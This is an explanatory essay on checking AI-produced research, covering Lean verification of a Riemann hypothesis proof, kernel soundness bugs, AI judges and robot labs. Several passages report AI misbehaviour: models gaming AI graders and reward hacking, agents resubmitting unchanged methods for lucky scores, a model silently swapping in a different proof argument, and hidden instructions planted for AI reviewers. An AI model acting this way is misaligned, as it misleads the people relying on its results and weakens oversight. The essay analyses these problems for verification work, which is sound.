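The hardest test of these questions came eight days later, on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

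### Does the formal statement match what people mean?

A formal statement can look right and be wrong. In Buzzard's example, somebody writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers with $n \geq 3$. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the claim is false. This slip is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove the statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. If the statement also required $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be positive and to add up to 0, no numbers would meet the conditions, so the theorem would be vacuously true and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it.

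Someone therefore has to read the statement and any definitions it uses that experts have not vetted. This can be a lot of reading. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list.

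He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom Math's code proves it. If a definition described the wrong group, the real group would be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that lets in too much, because a longer list is easier to prove complete.

For the classical Riemann hypothesis, the reading was short. The zeta function, $\zeta(s)$, is the sum $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$ for numbers $s$ greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½. Mathlib's formal version, in ordinary notation, is

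$$\text{if } \zeta(s)=0,\quad s \notin \{-2,-4,-6,\dots\} \quad\text{and}\quad s \neq 1, \quad\text{then } \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere. Lean defines 1 divided by 0 as 0, so Mathlib's zeta function gets an arbitrary value at 1, which the condition $s \neq 1$ excludes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that goes through the statement clause by clause, recounts that the first formal version lacked this condition, and that Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the version without the condition would have been false simply because of that value. The value is about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference. Experts had settled this before there was a proof to check. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*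 (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answered Buzzard's first question by pointing out that the formal hypothesis was already part of Mathlib and that experts had carefully vetted it.

That answer covers only the classical hypothesis. The release also proves three statements of its own about Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. People have described the result as a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a name mathematicians sometimes use for wider families too. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that here the name refers only to Dirichlet L-functions.

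The three statements are short, but details matter in them. Two of them cover only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. One of the simplest Dirichlet L-functions shows why 0 itself must stay out:

$$L(s) = (1-2^{-s})\,\zeta(s)$$

The first factor is zero at $s = 2\pi i k/\ln 2$ for every whole number $k$. These points all have real part 0, so the statement would have been false if it had included real part 0. Artificial Wasteland removed such conditions one at a time and used Lean to prove what each excluded. The results support the release's wording, but these statements have had far less scrutiny than those in Mathlib.

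OpenAI's October release did less well on this question. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 for which the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has the impression that it published before some of the formal proofs were complete. Still, a reader who assumed that the Lean code covered the main theorem would be wrong in about one case in eight.

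### Which Navier–Stokes problem?

A statement can match a problem's official wording but not the question most people wanted answered. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Problems, each with a million-dollar prize, is whether the equations can "blow up", meaning a smooth flow reaches infinite speed at some point. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had produced a Lean proof that they can.

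OpenAI's fluid is under an external force chosen to cause the blow-up. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that option C of the official 2000 problem statement allows such a force. Most specialists had been working on the version without a force. Nine days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that the blow-up disappears when the force is removed. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, concluded that the prize problem was settled but "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not".

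Silvestre's distinction seems right. OpenAI solved a problem that a specialist had written down 26 years earlier, and a proof assistant could not have detected that most of the field cared more about another one. (By 20 November there was also a readable but incomplete proof for the version without a force, according to Torres.)

There was also a dispute about the proof's origins. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting a method that he and Alpöge were using, and that OpenAI denied this. The Lean proof cannot show where OpenAI got the method, and its validity doesn't depend on that.

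### Does the code compile?

When Lean compiles a file, it translates the text into the kernel's language and passes each theorem to the kernel. For very large proofs, this takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, because Lean code can take other actions while it compiles, such as deleting files.

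Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled the Riemann proof on the day of its release. All 175,187 modules (files) compiled without an error. He confirmed that the proof's copy of the Mathlib library was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, which rules out a tampered definition there. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped write the proof. But within a day dozens of other people had also compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

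Code that compiles today may not compile next year. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the site applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files. Two no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Thirteen claims on the site's pages failed the first question because they went further than the theorems in the files.

### Does the code prove that statement?

Lean files can contain `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. They can add axioms, and a file that takes its conclusion as an axiom will compile. They can also change what symbols mean, so that the claim a person reads is not the one the kernel checks. In *Validating a Lean Proof*, the Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, where users need protection only against mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group.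 This is a sensible precaution, because models have often exploited the programs that score them.

One safeguard is a Lean command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. An unfinished proof would show up in that list as an extra axiom. The five main theorems of the Riemann release use only Lean's three standard axioms.

Another is a tool called comparator. According to Lean's documentation, it works as follows:

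1. A person writes the statement, called the challenge, in a separate file that does not depend on the submitted code.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data.
3. Outside the sandbox, where the submitted code can no longer interfere, it replays the data through the kernel and compares the theorem with the challenge.

According to Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, this guarantees that the submission proves the same statement as the challenge, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The guarantee assumes that the sandbox is secure and the kernel is correct.

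For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator was still running when Sutherland last updated his log on 20 November, but a second, independent tool had already matched all five theorems. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that both tools had confirmed the theorem was exactly Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis.

Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits found a bug that shows why it is useful to recheck exported data. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a fault in how Lean cut up text. The researchers used it to make Lean's editor show a nonsensical few-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem with the blue marks that normally mean a theorem is proved. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms exposed the trick. The bug affected every stable version up to and including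 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. Compiling it would therefore not have been enough on its own, but he also checked the axioms and ran other checkers on the exported proof.

### A correct Lean proof beside a different written one

When a paper comes with a Lean proof of its main theorem, readers may assume that the computer has checked the paper's argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that it may have checked a different one. In one test they gave GPT-6 Astra a theorem with a faulty proof. The theorem is that

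$$p(x) = x^3-x^2-x+1$$

is never negative for $x \geq -1$. The proof rests on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong: at $x=0$ it gives −1, while $p(0)=1$. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, instead, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is sound, but the written proof is still wrong.

The same kind of mismatch appears in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. One lemma in the paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a solution using $m+4$ derivatives of the input, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs $m+5$. Both arguments break a function into waves of frequency $k$. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about $1+|k|$, and each extra derivative of the input shrinks the bound by about the same factor. Four extra derivatives therefore leave a bound of about $(1+|k|)^{-3}$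 for each wave. In two dimensions, the sum of these bounds is finite because the exponent is below −2. The Lean code uses a cruder auxiliary result with an exponent of −4, which requires a fifth derivative. The paper and the Lean code also give different bounds on the effect of pressure, and argue for them differently.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they say they are not claiming that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They argue that the paper's lemmas need the same scrutiny as anyone else's. This matters to a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in other work, because no computer has checked that bound.

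They also prove that translating mathematics faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, though, as with the halting problem, particular cases may be much easier. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches in the two places they were worried about, it took just over three minutes each time, but confirming its findings by hand took them much longer. The mismatches arise because the AI system's goal is a proof that Lean accepts, and if the written argument has a gap, the easiest way to get one is to find another argument.

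The Riemann release avoids this problem because it has no written proof to disagree with, but that also leaves readers with no explanation of why the hypothesis is true.

### Could the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

Certain bugs can make the kernel accept a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. This happened in July 2026 with the Collatz conjecture, the conjecture that you will eventually reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, and the official kernel accepted it.

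de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what had gone wrong. Lean users can define new kinds of object, such as lists and trees. For some of the more complicated ones, the kernel generates an auxiliary definition. If a parameter of the new object did not appear in any of its parts, the kernel dropped it from the auxiliary definition without checking it, so an expression that made no sense could hide there. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after somebody reported the bug.

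Users who want more assurance run a second checker by a different programmer, expecting that two people will rarely make the same mistake. The Collatz file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but an unrelated bug made the old version wrongly accept the expression that the kernel never checked. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, so a current version would have rejected the file.

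Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, concludes from this in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel does too much. He compares storing huge proofs for a second check to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that it doesn't start either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

Evidence against part of his argument came out two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI system specialised in security and found several more mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught. These were faults found by a deliberate search, not false proofs already in circulation, so Paulson's historical point stands. But they show that a second checker can catch errors the first one misses.

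The Collatz case weakens the argument from independence. A single proof will rarely trigger two unrelated bugs by accident, but an author who knows about both can write one that does. Kumar thinks the overlap was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. He still concluded that Lean needed a checker proven never to accept a false theorem.

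Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, supervised Claude as it wrote such a checker, con-leche, together with the proof. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof shows that any collection of theorems con-leche accepts has an interpretation in ordinary set theory that makes them all true. A contradiction is never true, so con-leche cannot accept one if set theory is consistent. A mistake like the one in the Collatz case would have left a gap in this proof.

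The proof is about con-leche's source code, and the program that turns this code into something a computer can run could have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The same bug is very unlikely to exist in both Lean's and Rust's tools for running code.

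This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. If that kernel had an unknown bug, it could have accepted a mistaken proof. But for a false Riemann proof to be accepted, con-leche would also need a bug that the mistaken soundness proof missed, that bug would have to make con-leche accept the false Riemann proof, and every other checker would have to accept it too.

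Sutherland's log shows how the Riemann proof stood about five hours after it had finished compiling:

| Checker | What is distinctive about it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, on the compiled modules | The one Lean normally uses | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | Independent, written in Rust | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| con-leche, on the exported proof | Proved sound | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
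| lean4lean, on the compiled modules | Follows the official kernel's design closely | Accepted all, after a higher step limit for five |
| Official kernel, on the exported proof | Out of reach of the submitted code | Still running |

Older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined to check the proof, rather than rejecting it, because they did not support one of its definitions. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities listed the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers as having checked the exported proof. They declared "full confidence" that it was correct.

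### What people still have to do

The theorem is believable only if somebody reads its statement. Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a much shorter version of the Riemann proof on 25 November. According to its instructions, readers should look at one file of definitions, five statements and the list of axioms. Artificial Wasteland counts about twenty lines in total. These lines depend on Mathlib's definitions of the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, which many people have used and examined. The original and the shorter version use different releases of Mathlib, and Sutherland says he has not formally checked that the definitions are equivalent.

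Other theorems will need more reading. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Problems, currently depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Lean can help by proving that a new definition has the properties experts expect, such as a zeta function being zero at −2. A wrong definition will often fail such a test, but a person has to choose the properties and decide whether they are enough.

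For the Riemann proof, people also have to trust that at least one of the checkers works as intended on this file, that the computers and operating systems did not all fail in the same way, and that the axioms are consistent. According to Hales, logicians have shown that a logic close to Lean's can be translated into standard set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. If standard set theory turned out to be inconsistent, most proofs on paper would be in doubt too, so this risk is hardly a reason to prefer them.

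This base is small, and since July both people and AI systems have been searching it intensively for faults. Larger proofs may be harder to check. De Moura reports one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and warns that the current way of running independent checkers will not scale to libraries that large. For now, rechecking the Riemann proof with con-leche takes under four minutes on a machine with 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory.

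## What if no computer can settle whether the result is right?

A proof checker's kernel can reject a wrong step in a proof, but there is no equivalent program for checking that a drug works, that a powder contains a new compound or that word pairs improve a spam filter. Researchers in most fields have to rely on other checks, and passing some of these is much stronger evidence than passing others.

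### From formal proof to a model's own opinion

Ding and colleagues rank the checks available to research agents in eight levels, by whether a claim that passes the check must be true and how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right. The table lists the checks from strongest to weakest, with examples mostly from their survey.

| Check | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
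| Formal proof | A proof assistant checks a theorem | Any invalid step | A formal statement that doesn't mean what people think it does |
| Executable test | A program compares an equation's predictions with data the agent has not seen | An equation that predicts badly | The possibility that a different equation fits just as well |
| Physical measurement or simulation | A robot makes a thin film and measures how well it conducts | A film that a model wrongly expected to conduct well | Whether the finding holds for compositions the robot didn't try |
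| Comparison with sources | Someone compares a literature review with the papers it cites | Invented references and unsupported claims | A cited study that is itself wrong |
| Learned score | A model trained for the purpose scores written proofs | Errors like those in its training data | Answers that score well without being right |
| Human expert | A chemist reads an agent's plan for making a compound | A plan that conflicts with what chemists know | Errors in a persuasive argument, or in parts the chemist has no time to read |
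| Agreement between agents | Several agents debate an answer | A slip that only one of them makes | Errors they all make |
| The model's own opinion | GPT-4 grades the answers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that runs on GPT-4 | Some obvious faults | Many flawed answers, which GPT-4 could not reliably tell from correct ones |

An automatic test ranks above a human expert because a persuasive write-up cannot change its outcome. The ranking reflects how much passing a check proves, not how many kinds of error the check can catch. For example, specialists noticed that most of them cared about a different version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which no proof assistant could have detected.

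The middle of the ranking is debatable. Ding and colleagues put comparison with sources above expert judgement, yet they point out that an AI system can cite a real shadow on a chest X-ray and still reach the wrong diagnosis. A radiologist might catch that error, but someone who only confirmed that the shadow was there would not.

A model's stated confidence is weak evidence that its result is right. Programs that predict protein shapes, for example, give a confidence score for each part of the shape. That score estimates how often the program is right on cases like its training data, so it can be high even when the prediction for an unusual protein is wrong.

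A paper usually makes claims with different levels of support. In the study of spam filters, a test on unseen mail shows how many legitimate messages are lost, but the explanation of why word pairs help may be supported only by the agent's opinion. Ding and colleagues criticise papers in which the best-checked claim makes the others seem more credible.

### What developers let a reader check

When the available check is weak, a reader can still examine how the result was produced if the developers release enough material. Ding and colleagues screened 125 candidate works and coded 26 from their full text. Of these, 24 describe a system that runs, mostly for research on AI itself, and the other two are a study and a position paper.

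| What the developers disclosed | Systems (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How they selected the reported result | 16 (67%) |
| Random seeds or a trace of the run | 9 (38%) |
| Any method of checking that a result is new | 9 (38%) |

A reader who has only the code can start a new run, but it will probably produce a different paper. The reader needs the trace of the original run to find out where the numbers in the original paper came from.

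Nine of the systems use their results to decide what to do next. Ding and colleagues counted this loop as externally validated only if something outside the system, such as a physical measurement, determines whether a result changes the next hypothesis. Seven systems relied on an internal measure, such as a benchmark score or an automated reviewer's rating. For another, the developers claimed a closed loop but released nothing that shows how it works. Only CAMEO, a materials-research system from 2020, met the criterion, because it uses the last physical measurement to pick each experiment. CAMEO has no language model, so no system in the sample that uses one had an externally validated loop.

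That zero depends on a strict definition. Chemists did make the final candidate proposed by ChatBattery, a system that searches for battery materials, but this does not count because the system's loop had already ended. The finding is therefore about what steers the agents while they work, even though experiments have tested some of their ideas afterwards. A sound check also does not guarantee openness. CAMEO has such a check, but its developers released none of the materials the audit looked for.

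Ding and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in how they labelled the systems. One person did the labelling, and a second who checked ten of the systems agreed on 90 percent of the labels for released materials, but on only 60 percent for novelty checks and for the selection of results, and 50 percent for the level of autonomy. The second person read only abstracts, so the disagreements don't show that the first was wrong. Nobody tested whether the released code still runs. The figures for code and for seeds or traces are the most reliable, although with 24 systems a single mistake would change them by about four percentage points.

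### Adam and the A-Lab

A physical experiment is a strong check because its result doesn't depend on how well the agent argues. In practice, the strength of the check depends on what the instruments can distinguish, as two robot laboratories show.

Ross King and colleagues described the robot scientist Adam in *The Automation of Science* (2009). Adam looked for the genes behind "orphan" enzymes in yeast, which are enzymes that biologists believed were at work in the cell without knowing which gene produced them. It worked in steps:

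1. From a logical model of the yeast's metabolism and a database of genes in other organisms, it inferred which genes might produce the enzyme.
2. It took strains of yeast that each lacked one of those genes and chose nutrients that should affect their growth if the hypothesis was right.
3. It grew the strains with and without the nutrients, measured their growth and compared them with normal yeast.

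Adam recorded its hypotheses, experiments and results in a formal language, in more than 10,000 linked units covering 6.6 million growth measurements. Anyone who doubted a conclusion could trace it back to the measurements. King and colleagues confirmed Adam's conclusions with manual experiments. Ding and colleagues call Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own.

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 of 58 target compounds, which they described as novel. Computer calculations had predicted that the compounds would be stable. Software proposed recipes, and robots mixed and heated the ingredients. The laboratory identified the product by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern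 of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. A machine-learning model listed compounds that the powder might contain, and software fitted their calculated patterns to the measured one.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues reviewed the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found poor fits between the calculated and measured patterns, and argued that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were less ordered than predicted.

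This second problem is easiest to see in a crystal with two similar metals. The calculation may predict that they alternate in a regular order, while in the real powder they share the same positions at random. Both versions have the same chemical formula and nearly the same strong peaks. The orderly one has some extra weak peaks, which are easy to overlook. If software tests only for the orderly version, it will find most of the predicted peaks and report that the robot has made the new compound.

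The X-ray machine recorded the powder's pattern correctly, but the weak point was identifying the material from that pattern. The prediction and the identification both relied on the assumption that the atoms would be in order, so the measurement could not expose the mistake. Adam's conclusions did not depend on a single kind of measurement, because people repeated the test using other methods.

Ceder's team acknowledged that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the A-Lab had, but continued to defend the syntheses and replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the robotics, since the A-Lab did choose recipes, run them and adjust them without help. It is a weaker defence of the claim to have made novel compounds, because that claim depended on the analysis the team agreed a person could do better.

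Even a good measurement records only that something happened, so it doesn't test the explanation of why. Ding and colleagues note that an agent built on a language model can follow a correct protocol, obtain a real reading and then give an unsupported explanation for it.

### How AI judges work, and how they fail

When no test or instrument can check a result, many developers use an AI judge. They usually give a language model the work and instructions, such as a list of criteria, and ask for a score or a verdict. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examines AI reviewers that take a paper as a PDF and return a summary, its strengths and weaknesses, questions and a rating. Other developers train a model specifically to score work.

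A judge of either kind is a learned model, so nobody has written down exactly what it rewards, and small changes to its instructions can change its verdicts greatly. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, as rated by experts. With a standard prompt, the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B recognised only 5.4 percent of the unsound proposals and approved all the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6 percent of the unsound proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. LLaMA-3.3 is an old model and newer ones may do better, but the experiment shows that a judge's pass rate can depend more on the prompt than on the work.

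Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. A detection program had labelled 21 percent of the conference's 75,800 reviews as written entirely by AI. The researchers also generated new reviews of 60 papers with GPT-5.1 and Claude. GPT-5.1's average score was 7.3 and Claude's was 6.1, compared with 4.3 for the human reviewers. The generated reviews were also more repetitive. Claude's reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers contained the words "how does the method handle", whereas the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1 percent of papers.

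To test how easily authors could influence AI reviewers, Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each paper's source file and its AI review, and asked it to rewrite the paper. No person was involved, and nobody ran a new experiment. The average AI score rose by 0.45 points, which is not a large gain, and human reviewers may also prefer a better-written paper. But the rewrite takes a single prompt, and no conference rule forbids it. Some scientists have gone further and hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, in text that people can't see, which most conferences forbid. The problem reached a wider public in July 2026 through *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026), a *Science News* article about AI as a possible remedy for the crisis in peer review.

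AI reviews can still be useful. The AAAI conference supplied them alongside human reviews in 2026. Baumann and colleagues report that participants in a large survey preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought they were more likely to make too much of minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves. An author or editor can treat such a review as a list of possible problems and check each one. A high score can't be checked this way because it doesn't point to anything specific.

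A judge that resembles the author has a further weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 papers each contain an error, and that a judge unrelated to the author misses one error in five. That judge would let 20 of the papers through. If three such judges worked independently, only about one paper would get past all three ($100 \times 0.2^3 = 0.8$).

Now suppose half the errors come from a mistaken belief that the author and the judge both learned in training, for example that a certain statistical test suits a certain kind of data. The judge misses all 50 of those errors and 10 of the others, so 60 papers get through. Adding two more judges with the same training would only reduce that number to about 50.

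Nobody has measured how large the shared portion is for current research agents, but there are signs that it is not small. Baumann and colleagues found that different AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. This alone doesn't prove that the models share errors, because the AI reviewers might agree when they are right, and individual human scores may be noisy.

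Human and AI review scores can also be compared with the conference's decisions. When one accepted and one rejected paper are picked at random, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82 percent of the time, but the higher average AI score only 71 percent of the time. This comparison somewhat favours the human reviewers, because people wrote most of the reviews behind those decisions.

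Using a judge from another company may help, since Claude and GPT-6 Astra disagreed on many of the papers they both graded for integrity. But companies train their models on much of the same text, so judges from different companies are not necessarily independent.

Training a model on a judge's scores rewards it for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, not a controlled test, but reward hacking on automatically scored tasks gives reason to expect such behaviour.

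### Ten measurable failures and 92 research proposals

Two studies from August 2026, both involving Anthropic researchers, show how much depends on a good measure. In one, Chen and colleagues had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier work, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour and submit it to a separate program for scoring.

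For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$c_b = \frac{s_b - u_b}{1 - u_b}$$

where $s_b$ is the trained model's result, $u_b$ is the untrained model's, and 1 is a perfect result. A method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to increase the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90, 90 and 10 percent of the gap gets 43 percent, less than one that closes 50 percent on all three, although its ordinary average is higher. The agents therefore gained little by improving on some benchmarks and neglecting another.

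Chen and colleagues took several other precautions. The agents never saw the test questions, and nobody told them about an additional benchmark kept for later. They had to describe each method in writing before they saw its score. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on the additional benchmark. When agents worked towards only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over.

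For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well partly by luck.

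People selected the benchmarks, and language models grade the answers in some of them, so Chen and colleagues overstate slightly when they write in their summary that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The monitor that checked the agents' code for cheating was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that the agents would not have recognised as cheating. The researchers excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, including some in which an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but the true share of runs with cheating could be higher.

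The other study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tested whether models can tell good research proposals from bad ones before anyone carries them out. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, four to each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher scored the two at least two points apart and was strongly confident. A model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred, so guessing would get about 50 percent.

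The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77 percent of the time. Often no other person had scored both proposals in a pair, so they compared scores from different people. For the 50 pairs where one person had scored both, agreement was 83 percent. The models were tested on so few pairs that each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the other researchers is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger.

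Part of the gap comes from identifiable biases. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall result implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. A bias this consistent may be fairly easy to correct.

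The researchers' preferences are not a firm standard either. Before the discussions, they agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time when all levels of confidence were included. The 77 percent figure therefore applies to unusually clear cases. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. The objection is fair, because the researchers averaged about six minutes per proposal before the discussion.

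Even considered preferences may not predict which projects succeed. Ding and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. The high ratings did not hold up when a later study put the ideas into practice.

Models that are good at other tasks don't seem to be good at this kind of judgement as a result. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Extra reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48 percent at a low setting to 60 percent at the highest, but it did not reliably help the other models the researchers tried.

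Claude Opus 4.8 took part in both August studies. When it had to judge proposals, its choices were no better than guesses. When a benchmark scored its work, it found methods that beat the ideas of experienced researchers. The studies test different skills, but there is a simple reason why a model could do badly at one and well at the other. An agent with a reliable measure doesn't need to recognise a good method in advance, because it can try many and keep the best. If one proposal in 50 works and an agent tries 150, the chance of finding at least one that works is $1 - 0.98^{150}$, or about 95 percent. An agent that has to choose a single proposal by guesswork has a 2 percent chance. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the attempts as independent.)

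The same applies to Sherburn's test, in which Claude Opus 5.5 needed less computation than the best human expert. The score there also depended on how well the finished method worked.

But a long search also gives an agent more chances to find a flaw in the measure. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of scoring well through a loophole, at least one of 150 attempts will do so about 78 percent of the time. This is why Chen and colleagues' additional benchmark matters so much. A method that had only exploited the first set of benchmarks would probably have failed on it.

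For many questions in AI safety, such as whether a planned model will behave well in situations nobody has tried, there is no benchmark that an automated search could use to score its results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research by AI agents on such questions could contain systematic errors that neither the agents nor their human supervisors notice. The paper distinguishes this danger from deliberate sabotage by an agent and from a search that is known to have failed. A developer who knows the search has failed can postpone the next model, but one who is unaware of an error would go ahead, confident that the model was safe.

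## How good is human checking?

People who call for human checking usually assume that the checker would notice a mistake. Researchers began testing this long before AI systems could write papers. They deliberately put errors into manuscripts, send the manuscripts to reviewers and count how many errors the reviewers report.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran the best-known of these experiments at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and described it in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They added nine major errors and some minor ones to each of three reports of randomised trials. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, they asked 607 reviewers to take part. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper. On average,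 reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in one paper and at most 3.0 in either of the others.

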